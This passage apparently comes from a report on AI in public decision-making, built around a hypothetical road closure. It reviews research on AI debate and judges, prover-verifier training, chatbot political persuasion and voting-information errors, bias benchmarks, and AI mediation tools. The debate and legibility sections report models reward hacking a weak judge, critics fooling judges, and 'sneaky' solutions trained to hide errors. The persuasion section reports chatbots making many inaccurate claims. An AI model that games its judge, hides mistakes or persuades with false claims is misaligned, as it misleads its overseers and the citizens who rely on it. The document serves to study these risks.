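Gains of this size are about what we would expect from majority voting if people err independently. If three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. With 31 people who are each right 57.6% of the time, again erring independently, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Groups in which most members had started with the false general belief chose the true statement by majority vote only 42% of the time. Councillors from the same party, who have read the same briefing, may share a mistake in the same way.

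Other participants gave their own answers and then discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An authority that wants several opinions on a factual dispute should therefore at least collect them before any discussion.

### AI judges and AI critics

An authority might prefer a cheaper AI as the judge of the debate. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, and debate reliably helped few of them. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% of the time when it came second, so its choices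 depended partly on the order of the arguments.

The human participants improved more than GPT-5.2 because they started with less knowledge, but GPT-5.2 was still right far more often, probably because it already knew many of the facts. A council that only wanted the right answer about supersonic aircraft would have done better to ask the model.

Adding AI judges helped little when they were all copies of one model. When Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed a case in panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn at random from five different models, from 58% to 64%.

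AI judges matter most in training, where a model may need millions of verdicts. A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model working alone on mathematics problems quickly learned to do this. When the model faced a critic, the judge remained reliable throughout training. The researchers warn that without constraints on the model and the critic, the critic may also learn to fool the judge.

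A single critique may provide most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as it did without the critic. In the previous experiments, most additions to an AI's answer made people accept more or fewer answers overall, whether right or wrong. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

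In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often after seeing the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony. With only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell which of these problems caused the poor results. They also did not test people, though they cite earlier work in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code but sometimes invented flaws.

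The Mill Street official could ask a second AI to criticise the summary before he reads it. The city should first test that AI on summaries with planted errors. If it finds no more of them than he does, it would add little and might discourage him from looking for errors himself.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

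The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

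The verifier became harder to fool, and people benefited too. They could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training, even though the model now solved many more problems. They seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the training that makes honest work easier to check also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

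Training for legibility lowered accuracy. The model trained to produce checkable solutions was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to get right answers. To match the second model, someone using the first would have to correct half of its errors without spoiling any right answers. Users are more likely to manage that in school mathematics than in traffic forecasting.

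Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same answer. In their experiment with small models, accuracy was 57.0% before the rewriting and 56.9% after it. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

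In mathematics, the rewritten proof need not match how the first model found the answer, because a reader can check each step. A mismatch matters more for a public decision because, by Lazar's argument, the council owes residents an account of how it reached its decision. A justification that another system wrote afterwards does not provide that account. Both training methods also need many problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for road closures.

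### From the laboratory to a parliament or court

Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised topics because these often lack a verifiable answer. Their results therefore apply to the Mill Street forecast but not to the vote. Two AI systems could usefully argue about whether the closure will add more than 300 cars a day to a neighbouring street. If they argued about whether a quiet school street is worth longer journeys for carers, a councillor who changed her mind might have learned something, or she might only have been swayed by the more persuasive system. Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots can measure such changes of mind but can't show whether they are improvements.

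A debate between two fixed positions can also leave out a third option. The best option for Mill Street may be to close it to everyone except carers and residents, but debaters arguing for or against closure have no reason to suggest this. The judges in these experiments could only choose between two statements, while a parliamentary committee can amend a proposal.

Persuasive but wrong arguments are a risk in every format. As a debater, Claude Opus 4.5 had instructions to treat winning as its main objective and never concede. If an authority used such debaters, the official would hear an objection to every forecast, good or bad, and could learn nothing from the mere presence of one. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, so their disagreement is more informative. Two debaters that run on the same model may also miss the same errors.

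Courts also rely on opposing advocates, but they have protections that most of these experiments lacked. Lawyers can examine the other side's evidence before the hearing and question its witnesses, and they risk penalties if they mislead the court. The verified quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues are the closest equivalent to a court exhibit. Court judges also have more time. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, one claim took about 11 minutes. At that rate, if the Mill Street summary contained 30 factual statements, debating them all would take about five and a half hours, so the official would have to choose the few that the decision depends on.

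None of these studies tested judges who stood to gain from a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by a score that rewarded putting a high probability on the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A councillor whose party has promised to close the road has an incentive to reject the right answer if the evidence is against closing it. The results for COVID-19 sceptics are mildly encouraging because they show that people with firm views can still learn from a debate, but those judges lost nothing by changing their minds. Unlike a court, which can replace a judge who has an interest in the case, a council cannot exclude everyone with a political interest in a road. It could, however, ask several people outside the dispute to judge the factual questions separately and publish their answers before the vote.

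## Experiments and tests: how chatbots present political questions to citizens

Suppose the Mill Street closure becomes an issue in the next council election, and a citizen asks a chatbot which candidate to vote for. No official will review the reply before she acts on it. The chatbot can decline to answer, recommend someone, or list what the candidates have said about the road. Even for a list, which seems the most neutral option, the chatbot has to choose which statements to include, which websites to take them from, and whose argument to put first. Those choices can affect which candidate she prefers, even if the list is accurate.

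### What people ask and where the answers come from

Most political conversations with chatbots are practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, counting questions about benefits and official forms as well as elections. People asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion. These users had agreed to release their conversations or had made them public, so they may not be typical. Still, chatbots probably have more chances to influence citizens through the facts they select than through open argument.

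Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations, national outlets 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. A citizen who asks whether a candidate took money from developers may therefore get an answer based on different sources than a citizen who asks about the candidate's record. All the attacks in the test targeted Democrats, so the results cannot show whether chatbots treat attacks on Republicans the same way.

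Answers can also change over time. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US presidential election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated her more with the traits "compassionate" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The study did not establish what caused these shifts.

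### Persuasion with many facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far chatbots can move opinions when instructed to do so. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

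The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by an average of 11.8 points. Many small shifts can produce the same average as a few large ones, so this does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages adapted to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

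Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive but often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with that combination contained an average of 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

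The inaccurate claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of well-supported ones and uses weaker ones. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so something associated with making more claims, such as an impression of expertise, may explain part of the persuasive effect.

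A citizen who receives 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation has about 25 seconds to read and check each one. Links to sources would make checking easier, but people in the laboratory opened sources in only about a quarter of cases, even when they had a single answer to check.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters to support a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than those video advertisements typically have. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters,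 and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all the chatbots had instructions to rely on facts.

### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the researchers had arranged the conversation. Voters at home can ignore a political chatbot or leave after one reply. Two studies suggest how much this matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation. But in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), much longer exposure changed people's views little. Measuring how persuasive a chatbot can be in one conversation is therefore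 a poor way to predict an election. The field experiment does not rule out larger effects on people who ask a chatbot for advice because they are undecided.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct popular misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A warning about bias could therefore protect citizens from a slanted chatbot, but it could also make them reject a correction that most economists would support. Like expressions of doubt, such warnings help only if they appear on the answers that are actually biased.

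### Biased models and budget decisions

Chatbots can also influence how people would spend public money. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024). Participants gave opinions on political topics and divided a budget among four areas of government, before and after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The biased models moved participants' opinions and budgets towards their bias, even when it conflicted with participants' original preferences. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who knew more about AI. Most participants did not realise that the model had influenced them.

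These models were deliberately biased, but ordinary models also divide budgets differently. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. For Spain, GPT-4o gave an average of 7.9% to pensions and older people, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 25.6%. If people's budgets move towards the model's, two citizens with the same priorities could end up with different budgets because they used different chatbots.

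Governments spend about 40% to 45% of social budgets on pensions, and all four models allocated far less. This does not prove that the models were wrong, because their budgets also had to cover education, justice and the environment, which the comparison figures barely include, and their instructions mentioned problems such as Spain's housing crisis. A citizen may also want to spend less on pensions than her government does. An interface could show current spending beside the model's proposal so that she could see how large a change she was considering.

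### Tests of answers about voting

Chatbots still get many factual questions about how to vote wrong. In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 13.9% of answers about voting rules and procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

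The same model can give different answers when an app adds a web search or a notice about official sources. Testers therefore need to use the same interface as voters.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of questions about voting asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions asked in English. Averaging the results over all users would hide this difference, as would counting only wrong answers.

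Other tests in 2026 found higher failure rates, partly because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no false statement but omit, for example, that the voter needs identification. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

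Longer answers are more likely to contain mistakes. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. One ChatGPT guide listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Even if each statement in a 20-statement guide has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of such guides will contain at least one error.

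A link to a source does not guarantee that a statement is true. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes Wedgewood Polls, a firm that admitted on 20 October 2026 that it had fabricated survey data. Its numbers had reached several polling averages and chatbot answers about 15 races. A voter who followed a link to one of these polls would have found the same number the chatbot had given.

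Error rates also need to be compared with what voters would do without a chatbot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters will not spend hours researching their options at a county office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but noted that chatbots were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine. That accuracy is a reasonable standard for research on a disputed story but too low for a registration deadline, because the election authority publishes the right date.

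### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, compares a citizen's views with those of parties or candidates. The organisers publish a list of statements, the parties state their positions, and the citizen responds to the same statements. A fixed formula then calculates how well they match. A simple formula gives two points for the same response, one point when only one side is neutral, and none for opposite responses. In the Mill Street election, this formula could produce the following result.

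| Statement | Citizen | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Mill Street to through traffic | Agree | Agree (2) | Disagree (0) |
| Raise council tax to pay for carers' transport | Agree | Disagree (0) | Agree (2) |
| Build flats on the station car park | Neutral | Agree (1) | Neutral (2) |
| Total out of 6 | | 3 | 4 |

Candidate B is the better match. If the citizen counts the statement about the road twice because she cares most about it, A wins 5 points to 4. If the organisers leave out the statement about carers, A wins 3 points to 2. The organisers' choice of statements can therefore decide the recommendation, but candidates can see the list and complain about it before the election, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

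A citizen who asks a chatbot whom to vote for cannot see which statements it considered or how it weighed them. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked this question, which made them unsuitable for election advice. A chatbot has an advantage when the citizen does not understand a statement or cares about something that is not on the list. A designer could have a chatbot explain the statements and the candidates' positions, and use the published formula to calculate the match. Velez similarly suggested that chatbots should answer from a curated and verified database of political information instead of the whole internet.

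### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers train their models to treat political views evenly, and they publish the models' scores. According to TokenFeed, before the 2026 midterms Anthropic trained Claude's character, gave it standing instructions to be neutral, and tested how evenly it engages with requests from across the political spectrum. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for neutrality and Opus 4.7 scored 95%.

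One common form of this test gives the model two matching requests, such as one for an essay in favour of closing Mill Street and one for an essay against it. A grader, usually another AI model, compares the replies. If the first is three detailed paragraphs and the second is a short list full of warnings, the model fails. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) checks each reply for faults including presenting the model's own political opinions, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason.

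Neither approach tests whether the replies are true. Two equally detailed essays about Mill Street would pass a comparison even if both used invented crash figures. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in an election test, but the test was about preventing misuse, such as help with an influence campaign. A model can refuse every improper request and still give an outdated deadline, so this result is consistent with the finding that Claude's answers about voting were often wrong.

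Critics object that balance is itself a political judgement, because someone has to decide which questions are open to dispute and which views deserve a hearing. Sarah Cen, who led the study of 16 million responses, told Fortune that people had the same argument about radio, print and social media. Reasonable people can clearly disagree about a road closure, but other questions are settled. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, by Proof News, reports that when testers asked in 2024 about voter fraud in Georgia in the 2020 election, Claude called the allegations "a complex political issue". It should have explained that several official reviews had upheld the result, because treating this settled question as open favoured the side that was wrong.

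The results from Lin and colleagues show how accuracy can conflict with balance. If a model makes more inaccurate claims when it argues for right-wing candidates, removing those claims may shorten its replies in support of them. A grader who compares length and detail could then call the model biased against the right. A developer could look for other accurate arguments for these candidates, but there may not be equally many for every position. Users can reasonably disagree about whether equal length or equal accuracy is fairer.

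The tests are still useful despite this objection. A model that helps one party's supporters write to their representative but refuses the same help to another's is biased under almost any definition, and paired requests will reveal it. The tests are weakest where people disagree about what counts as a matching pair. Because a developer that writes its own test also chooses the pairs, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that the public and policymakers can have a say in how AI affects politics.

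### Refusing, balancing or arguing for a view

Refusal makes most sense when a wrong answer could keep someone from voting and an official source has the correct answer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about the 2024 UK general election. A chatbot that links to the election authority instead of stating a registration deadline cannot mislead anyone about the date. Refusing to name a preferred candidate also prevents one company from steering millions of voters in the same direction. But a refusal without a useful link leaves people to search alone, and the Spanish results suggest that some groups would have to do so more often than others.

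Balancing suits questions that depend on values. A citizen who wants to know whether Mill Street should close can learn that the closure would make the school street safer and some carers' journeys longer, then decide which matters more to her. She also learns why her neighbours disagree, which a refusal or a one-sided case would not show her. The chatbot should still say plainly which factual claims are false, even if this makes one side look worse. It could also tell her which arguments it left out to save space, since she cannot ask about an objection she has never heard of.

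A chatbot that argues openly for one side can be useful, because people often want to hear the best argument for a position, and an open advocate is easier to discount than a supposedly neutral adviser with a hidden preference. A citizen who already supports the closure may learn more from the best case against it than from a balanced summary. Arguing is also appropriate when the evidence clearly favours one answer, as it did on the Georgia election. More caution is needed on open questions, because the most persuasive chatbots in the persuasion experiments also made the most inaccurate claims. Debate experiments suggest a safer design, because people who heard two opposing AI advocates abandoned fewer right answers than people who questioned a single one. When a citizen asks for the case against the closure, the interface could therefore label the reply as one side's argument, link each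 factual claim to its source, and offer the opposing case beside it.

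## Experiments with groups: AI mediation and the display of collective decisions

A citizen who asks a chatbot about the Mill Street closure learns little about what her neighbours want. If the residents have to decide together, they need to know each other's views and reasons, and up to half of them may have to accept a result they voted against. Experimenters have tested two kinds of AI interface for such groups. One writes a statement that most members can endorse, and the other shows each member what the rest think.

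### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who never talk to each other directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question:

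1. Each person privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
5. The participants rank the drafts they receive, and a real election picks the winner.
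6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), participants in one of the experiments saw four drafts in each round.

The elections can use the Schulze method, under which a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head always wins. Suppose five Mill Street residents rank three drafts.

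| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close the road | Close it except to carers | Keep it open |
| Two | Keep it open | Close it except to carers | Close the road |
| One | Close it except to carers | Close the road | Keep it open |

The exemption for carers is the first choice of only one resident, but it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins. The rule tends to favour compromises like this in a divided group. It does not protect a small minority, because if four of the five residents put "close the road" first, that draft wins whatever the fifth thinks. The system also counts only the order in which residents rank the drafts. Nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but a resident who would lose her carer has no more influence than one who would lose a shortcut.

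### Agreement after mediation

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the mediator, writing statements for the other five, and could earn a bonus if the others preferred those statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Professional mediators might have done better than these group members. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarise the opinions fairly or include the minority's view.

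The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, perhaps partly because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers had other groups write critiques and then rank revised statements, some of which used the critiques and some of which ignored them. The groups preferred the statements that used their critiques.

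Mediation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a proposal, and the average gap rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise equals one such change in every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, which suggests that learning what others think is not enough. Groups did converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

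Agreement can grow because people have understood each other's reasons or because someone has found words they can all accept. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments do not distinguish these explanations. It proposes a test of whether participants have integrated each other's perspectives, which approval ratings do not measure. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%.

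The difference matters because mediation can change which side has a majority. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people representative of the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts. But unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all five Mill Street residents believed a false crash figure, it could appear in their statement as common ground.

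### What mediation can and cannot do

Several of the same researchers considered wider uses of the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They see the system's statements as non-binding proposals for people to discuss, amend or reject. By "common ground" they mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which can include an agreed description of their disagreement. For Mill Street, a useful statement might say that everyone wants a safer school street but that residents disagree about whether carers should have to make longer journeys.

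AI mediation is attractive mainly because language models can now read a thousand opinions at once, more than any human mediator could combine. However, a system that seeks approval from a large and varied group may produce a bland statement that nobody objects to. With so many opinions, it is also hard to check whether the statement reflects what people wrote or includes opinions that the model invented.

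Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The system would combine these statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results. Residents could read the statements at every stage and see where a point had disappeared, but each added stage is another point at which it could be lost. If a concern raised at one table has a 50% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the final statement.

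The fairness of the simulated election depends on how well the model predicts each participant's preferences. The model may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or explain themselves poorly, and their votes would then count for less even though the counting rule treats everyone equally. Participants may also misstate their opinions to influence the result. They had little reason to do so in the experiments because nothing depended on their statements, but a residents' association fighting the closure would have a reason.

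People who deal only with a mediator may also miss the trust and empathy that can develop face to face. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support these human relationships. But people may be more candid when nobody is there to judge them. Private mediation may work better for a group that needs to agree on a text than for neighbours who have to live with each other afterwards.

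A more basic objection is that deliberation should not aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. This objection is strongest when a group has to choose between conflicting values. A council does not need every resident to agree before it votes on Mill Street, and a statement that made residents seem to agree could hide from councillors the choice they have to make.

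### How Polis maps disagreement

*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine's single statement with the opinion groups that Polis (also written Pol.is) displays. Polis participants can write statements, such as "carers should be able to drive down Mill Street", and choose agree, disagree or pass for each one. They cannot reply to one another.

Polis records each person's votes on the statements as a row of numbers, for example 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. With 100 statements, each person has a position in a space of 100 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, so the software finds the two dimensions that preserve the most variation between people and uses them to draw a flat map. People who vote alike appear close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into opinion groups. Polis forms these groups from the votes, so it does not need anyone's party, age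 or address.

Polis can find statements with support across groups by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares. If 1,000 residents form a group of 700 and a group of 300, it would multiply the estimated share of the 700 who agree by the estimated share of the 300 who agree.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Product of the two shares |
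|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Mill Street to all through traffic | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.09 |
| Let carers use Mill Street if it closes | 60% | 70% | 63% | 0.42 |

The closure has more support overall, but the exemption for carers scores much higher across the groups. The ranking multiplies the groups' scores, so a low score in any group lowers the result, and the larger group cannot put a proposal first by size alone. The ranking shows where compromise is possible, but not that the exemption is a good idea or that the council should ignore the 66% who support full closure.

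This protection extends only to minorities that the software recognises as groups. Twelve residents who depend on carers may vote like their neighbours on everything else and so be scattered across the map. They can still submit their own statement for everyone to vote on, which they couldn't do with a summary that left them out. But somebody has to decide which statements to allow, and *Toward building deliberative digital media* notes that many organisations that use Polis have people or AI moderate submissions. Polis also records whether people agree but not why, so two residents who reject the closure for opposite reasons may appear side by side.

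### Showing people why they lost

With either method, a council must still decide against some residents. Without losers' consent, meaning people's willingness to accept a decision they oppose, those residents may ignore the decision or stop taking part. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other participants increases this willingness.

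The experiment had 181 participants in the United States, divided among four conditions. One group had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, their work and three policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. A second group saw a map of other people's views, a third had both the interview and the map, and a fourth had neither. Everyone voted on the three proposals and then saw a page announcing whether each had passed.

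The map showed each interviewee as a small figure. A language model used the interviews to place the figures from left to right by predicted support for the proposal, and vertically by how relevant the person's experiences were. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could then explore others. Each profile included recordings of the person describing relevant experiences. On average, participants opened about four profiles in total and listened for six minutes.

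The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The published estimates for the map apply to people who were not interviewed, and the middle column adjusts them for people who were.

| Outcome | Effect of the map without an interview | Effect of the map after an interview | Effect of the interview without the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
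| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Would abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Respected other participants | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Supported the policies | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

When there was no interview, the map clearly increased understanding and trust. The effect on trust was 0.71, which means that the average person who saw the map trusted the process more than about three quarters of those who did not. The map had no detectable effect on support for the policies, so persuasion does not explain the increase in trust. The map also did not make people more curious about the other participants or more willing to talk to them.

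The interview made people feel heard, but it significantly reduced the map's effect on trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had talked for 45 minutes felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. One interviewee said that when a proposal went their way, "they must have listened", but that they would not feel heard if it failed. A council that interviews residents at length may therefore raise expectations that its decision then disappoints.

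These effects may be smaller in practice. The comparison group received almost no information about the other participants, so even a page of written reasons might have increased trust. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the recordings, the profiles or the map. Participants also answered the survey soon afterwards, and none would be affected by the decisions.

### Trust in a vote that decided nothing

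The researchers made up the announced decisions so that every participant would lose every vote, because they wanted to study how people react to losing. Participants who voted for the $30 minimum wage read that it had failed, and those who voted against it read that it had passed.

To make the map match, the researchers selected a different set of profiles for each side. Predicted support for the minimum wage averaged 41% on the map that supporters of the policy saw and 63% on the map that opponents saw. The researchers did not alter the individual predictions, because participants might have noticed a mismatch between a person's words and their predicted position. Each recording came from a real interview, but the selection gave a false picture of what the whole group thought.

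Even so, the map raised agreement with the statement "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Some participants were suspicious. One who had not seen the map called the process "rigged". Another, who had seen it, wondered whether the percentages were real but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were, but the announced result was not. Hearing her own recording proves to a participant that the interface includes her, but she can't tell from it whether the interface represents everyone else accurately.

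This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but a public authority could use the same method to deceive people. It could choose an outcome, select sincere recordings that fit it, and play them for the people most likely to object. No recording would be fake, so checking for AI-generated voices would not reveal the deception.

Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe a decision was properly made. Actual legitimacy depends on whether the body had the authority to decide and counted the votes correctly, whether people's contributions could have changed the result, and whether those who lost can challenge it. People can be wrong about all of these. They may trust a fraudulent vote because they find the interface moving, or distrust an honest one because they saw only a percentage.

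Perceived legitimacy still matters, because an honest council needs residents to accept its decisions. But a good interface should increase trust in honest processes more than in dishonest ones, just as a good explanation should make people accept more right advice but not more wrong advice. Fulay and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because every participant saw a result fixed in advance. A follow-up could show some groups an honest map and a real result, and others a selective map and a false result. If trust rose equally in both conditions, the interface would be persuading people without helping them recognise a fair process.

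For Mill Street, the council could publish a single map of public opinion for everyone. Two neighbours on opposite sides could then compare screens, a check that would have exposed the selection in the experiment. A map slanted the same way for everyone would pass that check, so an independent body should also compare it with the full set of interviews and the official vote count. Residents would still need a way to appeal, because an accurate map does not show that the council acted lawfully.

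### Whether synthesis hides minority views

A map or group statement has to leave things out, and critics worry that minority views will be left out first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public deliberations tend to under-represent these views.

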